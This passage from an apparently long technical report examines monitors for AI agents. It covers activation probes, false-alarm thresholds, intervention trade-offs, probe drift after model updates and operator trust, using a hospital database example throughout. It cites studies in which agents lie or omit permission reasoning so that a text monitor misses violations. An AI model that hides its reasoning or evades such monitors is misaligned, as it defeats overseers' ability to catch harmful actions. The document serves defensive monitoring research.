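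| AgentDojo | Last token's activation | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo | Average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Web tasks | Text and activations | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The second AgentDojo monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting. This can happen because AUROC covers every threshold, while an operator with a tight limit on false alarms can use only the highest ones. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is then 0.92. But a threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% must lie among those high-scoring harmless cases, so every harmful case falls below it.

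Part of the gap in AgentDojo also arises because the AUROC of 0.92 compares single attempts, while false alarms are counted per case. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold. Gao chose to count per case to represent systems that retry their tasks, and the results varied widely with fewer attempts.

The other AgentDojo monitors raised more false alarms than intended. Their thresholds were meant to keep false alarms to 10% of harmless cases, but the monitor that read the last token's activation reached 18.7%. A text monitor and a monitor that combined text and activations each reached 20.0%. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring, so the two sets probably differed. Such a difference can make a threshold miss its intended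 false-alarm rate even when nobody has changed the agent or the monitor.

False alarms were also unevenly spread, which the averages don't show. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's overall false alarm rate was 2.7%, but all of the false alarms occurred in tasks that involved the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. A hospital might similarly find that one department receives nearly all the interruptions.

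In the web tasks, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set an alarm threshold even at the 10% limit. Without a threshold, the monitors never raised an alarm, which a careless report could present as a false-alarm rate of zero.

The activations did help in the first two settings. For high-stakes messages, text features alone caught 38% of cases at the 5% setting, and adding activations raised this to 64%. For refusals, the figure rose from 61% to 72%. Gao nevertheless concludes that none of the four settings supports a claim of a valid alarm policy. That claim required, among other things, detecting at least 80% of cases at both settings. Gao chose the 80% threshold for the project, and an operator could reasonably choose another.

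An exploratory result suggests that optimising for AUROC can be counterproductive. When Gao trained the refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version tuned for the 5% setting did worse than the original, so the method is not yet reliable.

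The AgentDojo evidence is limited to one small model and one type of attack, and its 38 harmful cases are just short of the 40 that Gao had set as a minimum. It shows that a high AUROC is not enough to justify an alarm, but it does not show that activation alarms usually fail.

### Whether activations add information

Gao also presents a theoretical argument against expecting too much from activations. A model's activations are the result of a fixed calculation on its input. Let O be everything the model has read, A its activations and Y the agent's later behaviour. Then A = f(O), where f is the calculation the network performs, and

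I(Y; A | O) = 0

This means that learning A adds no information about Y for someone who already knows O. Anyone with the full input and a copy of the network could compute the activations, so a perfect predictor that uses the input is at least as accurate as any predictor that uses the activations.

Real monitors are far from perfect predictors. A chess position contains everything needed to work out the best move, but most players would still benefit from seeing an engine's analysis. Similarly, a small text classifier can't reproduce the computation of a network with billions of parameters, but the activations give it the results with almost no extra computation. They may also help it learn from fewer examples. The argument that the text already contains everything the monitor needs doesn't apply if the monitor sees less than the model does, for instance because the hospital's logs leave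 out patients' names.

An operator therefore needs to know whether a probe beats the text monitor they could run instead. In Raghav's test on Qwen3-32B, the probe picked out the call that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.98. A ready-made language-model monitor with no training on this task reached 0.75, but a simple word-count classifier trained on the same labelled calls as the probe reached 0.96. So most of the probe's advantage over the ready-made monitor came from training on labelled examples, and very little from access to activations.

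*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports a similar result for unauthorised actions. Just before the agent acted, activations predicted violations with an AUROC of 0.941, but a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning did slightly better. When the researchers told agents to leave permissions out of that reasoning, the activation monitor reached 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the monitor that read the reasoning. Activations seem most valuable when the text a monitor reads has become less informative.

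### Choosing a response

When an alarm goes off, software can block the action, undo it, warn the agent, move the system into a safe state, or hold the action until a person decides. Each response has a different cost if the alarm is false:

| Response | Hospital example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The deletion doesn't run | Duplicates remain, and the agent may look for another route |
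| Undo | Software restores the records and the agent tries again | The agent may abandon a correct approach |
| Warn | The agent receives a message that it may be making a mistake | The agent may doubt a correct answer |
| Safe state | The agent can read the database but not change it | All clean-up work stops until someone restores access |
| Ask a person | The command waits for an administrator | The work is late, and the administrator has read another false alarm |

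The best threshold depends on the agent's action as well as the response. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that intervenes most readily when the agent is about to do something destructive and least readily when the agent is gathering information. The system also smooths its scores and asks a language model to confirm high-risk cases. The hospital could similarly hold a bulk deletion at a score of 0.40 and let a search run at 0.90.

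One probe can also have two thresholds. Raghav suggests a low one that sends a call for review and a much higher one that halts the agent. The reviewer should have information the probe lacks. When Raghav required both the probe and a text monitor to flag the same input before halting the agent, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaks, while the probe alone caught 10. An administrator who can look up the affected patients, or software that checks the finished command, has a better chance of telling a real alarm from a false one.

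Human review often comes too late to prevent an agent's action. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a monitor that OpenAI built with GPT-5.4 Thinking for its internal coding agents. It reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, rated its severity and passed suspicious cases to people. Reviewing interactions afterwards can still reveal a pattern of misbehaviour and limit further damage. OpenAI hoped reviews would eventually become fast enough to happen before the agent acts.

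Stopping an agent safely doesn't get its work done. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of studies that swap parts of agent systems, cites a simulation in which a system without the ability to return to a checkpoint still contained 99.5% of the problems, but completed only 2.6% of its tasks, down from 83.3%. An operator who measured only containment would have seen no difference between the two versions.

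### When stepping in makes things worse

Interventions can also turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when the benefits outweigh this cost. They use three quantities:

- p, the *failure rate*, is the share of tasks the agent fails when nobody intervenes.
- r, the *recovery rate*, is the share of those failures that become successes with intervention.
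- d, the *disruption rate*, is the share of the agent's successes that become failures with intervention.

Intervention gains p × r of all tasks and loses (1 − p) × d, so the change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

The researchers tested the rule with a critic, a small language model that reads the transcript of a run and predicts whether it will fail. On held-out tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The software could intervene up to three times per task.

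In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent was Qwen-3-8B. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%, so the threshold was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the tasks without intervention, which is above the threshold. The formula therefore predicts a gain:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

That is 4.5 percentage points, and undoing actions gained 4.7 points in the pilot. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings worked best, raising the success rate by 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. Intervention helped here mainly because the agent had few successes to lose.

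The same critic made an agent that usually succeeded perform much worse. On questions that require facts from several sources, MiniMax-M2.1's accuracy fell from 64% without intervention to 38% when the software could undo its actions. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points on the same questions. On a smaller set of general assistant tasks, every form of intervention lowered MiniMax's score by at least 30 points.

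The damage came from interruptions at the start, when the agent already had the right answer. In one example, the question was which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted and the agent began a search. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent used up all its steps without giving an answer. With MiniMax, the share of questions that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

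A more accurate critic would help only modestly. On the same questions, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the three models would have gained 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and choosing the better result could gain 7 to 11 points if the choice were always right. The hospital could run tasks twice on two copies of its database, but not with an agent that sends emails.

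The critic reads transcripts, so these results concern intervention, not how well activations can be decoded. A probe that triggered the same interventions would face the same trade-off. The review that cites the containment simulation cautions that such results don't show that accurate monitoring is harmful in general.

### Weighing harm against disruption

The formula by Vasudev and colleagues treats every failure as equally bad, which suits question-answering but not patient records. Suppose a prevented harm is worth K disrupted tasks. Intervention is then worthwhile if

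K × pr > (1 − p)d

where p is now the share of tasks that are harmful and r is the share of harmful tasks that intervention prevents.

Take the monitor from the start of this section, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. If it blocks every command it flags, r is 90%. If half of the false alarms ruin the task, d is 0.5%. With 1 harmful task in 10,000, blocking is worthwhile if K exceeds

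(0.9999 × 0.005) / (0.0001 × 0.9) ≈ 56

Losing thousands of patient records is surely worse than 56 unfinished clean-ups, so the hospital should use this monitor even though more than 99% of its alarms are false. That many false alarms would not be justified if the monitor only caught spelling mistakes.

This assumes that alarms keep leading to the response. If an administrator has to approve each one and starts dismissing them unread, r falls and the calculation changes.

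### Leaving time for the agent to recover

Many errors need no intervention because the agent corrects them itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop software, and found that the agents recovered from 725 without help. They recovered from 55% of errors in tasks on a simulated desktop, in a median of two steps, and from 33% in web tasks, in a median of three. Some recoveries took much longer, up to 78 steps.

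The recovery rate also depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors on the desktop tasks, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. If this trend continues, an intervention policy that suited an older agent may interrupt a newer one too often.

Duan and colleagues recommend that operators intervene mainly on errors the agent is unlikely to fix. They trained a system to predict from the last few steps which errors would remain unresolved, and it identified between 59% and 75% of them, depending on the model. They didn't test whether acting on these predictions improves results.

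As with late readings, waiting makes sense only while the error is reversible. If the hospital's agent opens the wrong table, the monitor can wait two or three steps for the agent to correct the mistake, but it should pause a permanent deletion immediately.

### Trying an alarm before relying on it

An operator can test a new monitor before letting it trigger alerts. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a working agent system whose monitor starts in "shadow" mode, with its verdicts shown only in a separate part of the daily report. The operator switches on the alerts once the monitor has proved reliable.

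In shadow mode, the hospital could count how many clean-ups would have set off an alarm and check how many of those alarms were correct. It couldn't measure the recovery or disruption rate, because it would never interrupt the agent. To measure those rates, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run both with and without intervention.

A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate. At the household pilot's success rate, 50 tasks contain about five successes, so even with a few repeats, the 56% disruption rate is based on very few cases. At the hospital, if 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, a pilot of 100 ordinary tasks has a 99% chance of containing none, so the hospital would have to construct harmful tasks and run them on a copy of its database.

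## When a decoder stops matching the agent

In a pilot, the hospital tests its alarm on one version of the agent doing one kind of work. Later it may install a new version, assign the agent to billing records, or face an attacker who wants records deleted. Any of these can cause *calibration drift*, in which scores and thresholds no longer mean what they did when engineers set them. Some changes also make the decoder worse at ranking harmful commands above harmless ones, which is harder to fix.

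### Three kinds of change

If the agent's weights change, the same command produces different activations, and a probe trained on the old ones may misclassify them. If the inputs or tasks change, the network stays the same but computes activations unlike those in the probe's training data, as happened when the Gemini probes were run on very long prompts. If harm becomes more or less common, the activations for each kind of command can stay the same, but the probability that an alarm is correct changes.

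If harmful tasks rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the share of correct alarms from the monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 0.9% to 8.3%, although both rates and the AUROC are unchanged. Scores meant as probabilities can be much further off. For example, a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands might give a command a 0.80 probability of being harmful, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful in deployment, the odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, and the real probability is about 0.04%.

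Changes to the agent's weights or inputs can make the decoder's threshold unsuitable, worsen its ranking of commands, or do both. Suppose the scores of harmless commands follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful commands follow the same distribution centred on 3. A threshold of 2.33 then falsely flags 1% of harmless commands.

| Change | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
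|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1.5 | 1.0% | 20% | 0.86 |

With 10,000 harmless commands a day, the upward shift produces about 340 false alarms instead of 100, so someone will probably notice. The downward shift is more dangerous because the display raises fewer alarms while missing 43% of harmful commands instead of 25%. Moving the threshold by 0.5 would correct either shift. No threshold can correct the change in the last row, where harmful and harmless scores overlap more than before.

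### Which updates break a probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured what happens when engineers update a model but keep the old probe, using Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and private data such as names and addresses, and to tell whether a request that looks unsafe really is. Each probe read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each probe on different samples.

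Five of the twelve updates were forms of *quantization*, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used small add-on weights produced by *fine-tuning*, or further training on new examples. Duan trained these weights for general instructions, safety or removing private data from text, and tested each set both as a separate part and merged into the model, which made six of the updates. The seventh added safety weights to a compressed model. Three of the compressed versions weren't publicly available for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned comparisons.

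Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable:

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression with bitsandbytes | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Compression with GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Compression with SmoothQuant | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, separate weights | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
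| Fine-tuning, merged weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The same probes were damaged by almost exactly the same amount whether the weights were kept separate or merged, so the cause is the change in the model's calculations, not how engineers serve the model.

The probes for private data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of comparisons. The rate was 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that look unsafe. These averages include the compression updates, which caused only 16 large drops across all four monitors. The private-data probes had 360 large drops, so fine-tuning caused at least 344 of them, or 82% of those probes' 420 comparisons with fine-tuned models.

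Duan suggests that private data is a fine detail that training can easily displace, and that some of the fine-tuning involved this kind of text. But training a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it. Safety training left the probe for unsafe-looking requests comparatively stable.

A small drop in AUROC can also hide a larger loss in detection at the thresholds an operator would use. The median AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but their median detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

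### Evidence that the signal had moved

An old probe could fail because fine-tuning had erased the information it used, or because the information was now in a different direction in the activations. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there.

This allows a repair without new labels. Engineers run the same prompts through the old and new models and record both models' activations for each one. They then fit a matrix A that turns each new activation into a close approximation of the old one. During deployment, the old probe takes A · h′ as input, where h′ is the new activation.

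Suppose fine-tuning swaps two entries, so that an activation of (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). A probe with weights of 1 and −1 gave the old activation a score of 2, but gives the new one −2. The fitted table swaps the entries back, which restores the score to 2. Real updates mix thousands of entries, but the correction works the same way.

Duan tried this *label-free realignment* on 216 comparisons. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. The definition of a repair was generous. A probe had to regain half of the AUROC it had lost or get back above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.71 would count. Typical results were much better. The private-data probes had lost between 0.13 and 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. When Duan deliberately mismatched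 the pairs of activations, the repair failed badly, which suggests it depended on real correspondences between the two models.

Realignment may not work as well on a large agent. Both models were small, the probes were simple, and the high-stakes examples came from templates. Most of the probes read only the prompt. In a separate check, updates lowered AUROC by 0.082 for probes that read the model's answers, compared with 0.030 for those that read prompts. Duan also judged repairs by AUROC, so the hospital would still have to test its threshold after a repair.

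Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, designed probes that are less sensitive to such changes. Their probes read the angles between an activation u and the activations v of a few hundred fixed reference texts:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

If an update rotates all the activations together, the angles between them stay the same. After an update, engineers only have to run the reference texts through the new model, without labelling anything.

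These probes lost less accuracy after updates than standard probes did, and they often worked on a different model. On one set of safety prompts, probes had an average AUROC of 0.949 on the models they were trained for and 0.864 on other models. But some probes failed on a new model even though its activations contained the information, so an operator would need labelled cases to check whether a transferred probe works.

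### Examples the agent didn't produce

A probe can fail to match the agent from the first day if its training examples differ from what the agent does on its own. Engineers seldom have enough real examples of harm, so they ask a language model to write some or tell the agent to misbehave. If the hospital got its 50 harmful commands by telling the agent to delete both copies, its probe may have learned to recognise that instruction, which will be absent when the agent makes the same mistake unprompted.

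Kirch and colleagues found that the effect of the method for generating examples "varies greatly by behaviour" (cited in Checkervarty, 2026, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*). The method matters most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response rather than its wording. They also concluded that closing the gap between training and use may require much more varied examples.

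Deception depends on intent. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models produced themselves. In one part, a reader can recognise the lies only by knowing what the model knows. Probes trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive missed these lies, as did a language model that read the transcripts. A probe trained on Liars' Bench detected them, so the activations probably contained the information needed to recognise them, though that probe could also have learned some peculiarity of the collection.

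Checkervarty compared training on made-up and real conversations for three kinds of probe on Gemma-3-27B. All three reached an AUROC of about 0.98 when the training conversations came from the same sources as the test. The probe for whether a reply follows the user's instruction reached only 0.71 when trained on 590 conversations written by a language model that had seen just a definition and an example.

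The main reason was that the training examples didn't cover enough kinds of failure. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing needlessly, contradicting a document or adding invented details, and training on one kind of failure did little to help the probe detect the others. On real conversations, instruction probes trained on one kind of case had a typical AUROC of 0.59 on the other kinds, compared with 0.87 for high-stakes probes.

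The hospital could run the same test before deployment by listing the ways a clean-up can go wrong, collecting examples of each, and checking whether a probe trained on one kind of mistake detects the rest. If it doesn't, the hospital needs examples of every kind, though perhaps not many. In Checkervarty's tests, adding 7 to 17 examples of a given kind typically produced half of the possible improvement on that kind. These results don't show how well a probe trained on instructed misconduct would detect unprompted misconduct, because the test conversations weren't examples of the monitored model's own unprompted behaviour.

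### Robots in a changed scene

A robot's inputs change whenever somebody dims a lamp or bumps a camera. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe on simulated runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. The probe separated the moments just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the image shifted instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Even the higher figure overstates how well the probe would work on new tasks and starting positions, because the test runs repeated those used in training.

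Thresholds can fail on new tasks too. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* reports that existing conformal methods met their false-alarm limit in at most 21% of test runs on unseen tasks. A method that limits false alarms and late detections together met its false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of runs, partly because it set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. In those cases, the operator at least knows that the detector isn't good enough.

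*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found less of a problem. Its detector gave successful runs similar scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that its thresholds carried over well. An operator would need to test the detector on the new task to know which result applies.

Engineers can prepare for some changes by creating them in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train failure detectors and set their thresholds. On a physical arm controlled by π0, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Always predicting failure would have scored higher, at 0.73, because most runs failed. With π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

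A detector can also keep learning after deployment. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of physical robot arms, switching the task or controller version with no signal to the detector. A fixed detector's AUROC averaged 0.62 before the switch and 0.54 after. Its ranking had become poor, so a new threshold would not have helped.

Jadhav and colleagues' alternative refits only the detector's last layer after each run, using whether the run succeeded, and keeps the new weights close to the original ones until it has seen enough outcomes. Its AUROC after the switch averaged 0.66. For the first ten runs it did no better than the fixed detector, but over runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 to the fixed detector's 0.51. Before the switch it scored 0.56, below the fixed detector's 0.62, because learning from a few outcomes added noise. They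 haven't yet tested it on a robot in operation.

### Noticing drift in service

The hospital knows when it installs a new version of its agent, so it can first replay labelled commands through that version and compare the results. Duan recommends this kind of check after any fine-tuning. If an operator has too many probes to check at once, software can use the properties of the old probes and the type of update to estimate which are most at risk. In Duan's tests, checking the 30% of probes that this method ranked riskiest found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than checking probes chosen by cruder methods.

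The hospital can detect unannounced changes by inserting *seeded test cases*, tasks with a known harmful action, into a copy of the system during normal operation. If the detection rate has fallen from 90% to 60%, 50 cases will set off about 30 alarms instead of 45, a difference too large to be due to chance. But test cases about duplicate patients won't reveal that the probe fails on billing records, so the hospital has to write new ones when the agent's work changes.

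The hospital can track the distribution of scores without labels. Because harm is so rare, the share of commands that set off the alarm nearly equals the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 commands a day and a 1% rate, the hospital should expect about 100 alarms a day, give or take 20 if the commands are independent. The rise to 340 in the earlier example would stand out on the first day. A plot of all the scores would also show the downward shift.

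Score tracking can't reveal a change that affects only harmful commands. If 1 in 10,000 commands is harmful, the hospital has about one a day, too few to visibly alter the distribution of scores. Score tracking can also detect a change late. Jadhav and colleagues tried an automatic drift detector, which in one set of simulated tests responded a median of 17 runs after the change. In all six sets of tests, retraining the failure detector on recent runs whenever the drift detector responded made the failure detector's ranking worse than leaving it alone, because retraining discarded useful older data.

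Auditing unflagged commands can reveal missed harm, but random audits need very large samples. After the downward shift in the earlier table, about 1 in 23,000 unflagged commands would be harmful, so the hospital would have to review roughly 70,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It could start with commands that score just below the threshold. Between 1.5 and 2.33, about 1 command in 750 would be harmful, so about 2,200 reviews would give the same chance. Some random audits are still worthwhile, because reviewing only this range would miss harmful commands whose scores have fallen below 1.5.

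### Thresholds that adapt

An operator can also let software adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for doing this. They designed it for prediction ranges, such as a range for the next day's stock-market volatility, but it also works for alarms. After each harmless run, software computes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

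where α is the false-alarm rate the hospital wants, αₜ is the rate the software currently aims for, and eₜ is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how quickly the rule reacts. Software then places the threshold so that a share αₜ of recent harmless scores lies above it.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. With α at 5%, each false alarm lowers αₜ by 0.475 percentage points, which raises the threshold. Each quiet run raises αₜ by 0.025 points. These changes cancel out at 19 quiet runs per false alarm, which is the 5% rate the hospital wanted.

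Ordinary conformal prediction requires new runs to resemble old ones, but this rule has a guarantee that holds however the scores change. After T harmless runs, the average false-alarm rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

If α₁ is also 5%, this comes to 191/T, so the average is certain to be within one percentage point after 19,100 runs. A step size of 0.05 cuts this to 2,000 runs but makes the threshold less stable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the rule by tuning the step size over time.

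The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A day of constant false alarms followed by weeks of silence could satisfy it.

### The shortage of labels

The update rule depends on knowing whether each run was harmless. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume the true answer is available every time. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* illustrates the problem with a mail-sorting centre where software reads the postcodes. If a person supplied the correct postcode for every letter, the centre would not need the software.

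Some methods need fewer labels. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends adaptive thresholds to labels that arrive only occasionally. Other methods allow for late labels, but *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that delays can make the threshold overshoot, because the software makes several more decisions before labels show the effect of its last adjustment.

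Controlling false alarms is fairly easy for the hospital because an administrator already reviews the commands that set off the alarm, and nearly all the rest are harmless. But the hospital can't skip the reviews and count every alarm as false. If harmful commands became more common, the software would respond to the extra alarms by raising the threshold when the hospital needed it unchanged.

Jadhav and colleagues showed in simulation, where failures were common, that updating a detector's threshold after failed runs can make it miss most failures. They normally updated the threshold only after successful runs, since only those can produce a false alarm. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector flagged 94% of failures and 8% of successes. When they updated the threshold after every run, it rose until the detector flagged only 29% of failures and 0.5% of successes.

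Stopping a run can also leave it without a label. If software halts a robot because it predicts the robot will drop a cup, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Jadhav and colleagues simulated letting half of the flagged runs continue so that the detector could learn from them, and the detector lost little accuracy. The hospital can't let half of its flagged deletions go through, so its labels have to come from an administrator's judgement or from trials on a copy of the database.

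Adapting the threshold to limit missed harm would take far more data. Suppose the hospital used the same rule on harmful tasks, with a target of missing 10% and a step size of 0.05. It would need 380 harmful tasks to guarantee an average miss rate within five percentage points of the target. At a rate of 1 harmful task in 10,000, it would have to run 3.8 million tasks to get that many, and it would have to identify all 380, including the ones its alarm had missed.

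## How operators use and misuse the display

An adaptive threshold requires someone to label the alarms. At the hospital, the administrator labels them and also decides whether each held command runs. The protection a monitor gives therefore depends on how well a person judges its readouts.

### Wrong alarms, ignored alarms and quiet displays

The administrator can make three different mistakes:

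| Mistake | The agent's command | Monitor | Administrator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong alarm | Removes one record from each pair | Alarm | Blocks the command | Duplicates remain |
| Ignoring a right alarm | Removes both records | Alarm | Approves the command | Patients disappear from the database |
| Not looking | Removes both records | No alarm | Doesn't check the clean-up | Patients disappear and nobody notices |

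Over-trust leads people to accept wrong alarms and to stop looking when the display shows no alarm. People often ignore correct alarms because of *alarm fatigue*, in which they stop paying attention after many false ones. Fixing one kind of mistake can make another worse. If the hospital tells its administrator to be more sceptical of alarms, the administrator will block fewer correct commands by mistake but may let more of the harmful ones through.

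People ignore correct alarms for reasons other than fatigue. The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue in June 2026 had investigated the alarm and found an explanation that seemed innocent.

Operators find it hard to keep checking a quiet display because the checks almost never find anything. In a million tasks, the earlier monitor with a 90% detection rate raises no alarm on about 990,000, of which 10 are harmful. An administrator who checked 50 of these every day would find a harmful one about once every five years. A better monitor would make such finds even rarer. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists consistently reliable automation among the conditions that encourage over-trust, along with inexperience and a heavy workload.

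### Showing plans, reasons and predictions

One response is to show the operator more about what the agent is doing. Human-factors researchers call this *transparency*, and many of their experiments follow a model that divides the information into three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the levels, which for the hospital might look like this:

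| Level | Information | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and plans | Will delete 6,400 duplicate records |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The records match on name and date of birth |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | 3,200 patients will have no record left |

A decoded intention belongs mainly to the first level. The prediction in the last row would be more useful to the administrator. Software could make that prediction without a decoder, by running the command on a copy of the database.

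Experiments with uncrewed vehicles gave early support for transparency. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of vehicles with help from a planning agent. They performed better when the display showed more information about the agent, without taking longer to decide or reporting a heavier workload. According to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of five such studies, their trust in the agent rose only when the display also included uncertainty.

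Another experiment used a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, and repeated the mission with four versions of its display. The first version showed the robot's state and goal. The second added its main reason for acting, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when they could see its predictions than when they saw only its state and reasons. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was about the same with every version.

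Across the five studies, Bhaskara found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance. But in some of them, adding still more information made performance worse.

### When more reasoning led to worse decisions

The clearest example comes from the convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues. In the first, 60 people, mostly students, each guided three simulated vehicles through a town. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, 6 of them wrong. Participants could spot the wrong ones by reading messages from their commander, but they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions.

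The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation, and the second also saw the reason for it. The third saw both, along with the age of the underlying information, such as one hour or four hours.

| Average result | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
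| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 75 | 80 | 73 |
| Trust in the agent, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When shown no reason, people accepted 54% of the wrong suggestions, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Showing the reason cut this to 19%, but adding its age raised it to 44%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the differences in rejected suggestions, decision time and mental demand were not.

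Wright and colleagues think participants found the age of the information ambiguous. A four-hour-old report might be out of date or still the best available, and RoboLeader didn't indicate which. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a related analysis of eye movements and responses, concludes that people who saw no reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were probably overwhelmed. Either problem can lead a person to approve a bad suggestion.

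Participants reported the least trust in the version of the display that helped them most. They were apparently more critical of RoboLeader when they could see its reasons, as a supervisor should be. A hospital that chose its display by surveying operators' satisfaction could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

In the second experiment, another 60 people could see hazards on both the current route and the suggested one, while people in the first experiment had seen only those on the current route. RoboLeader also gave longer explanations. The three groups accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong suggestions, and these differences could easily be due to chance. They took 11 to 12 seconds to decide whether to accept a wrong suggestion, again with no clear difference between groups.

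Among people who saw only a recommendation, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in one experiment to 1.00 in the other, where the map showed both routes. The two experiments had different participants, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment, but it suggests that information the operator can check independently may help more than further detail about the agent's reasoning. For the hospital, that means showing the administrator which patients a command would affect.

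### Visible workings and missed mistakes

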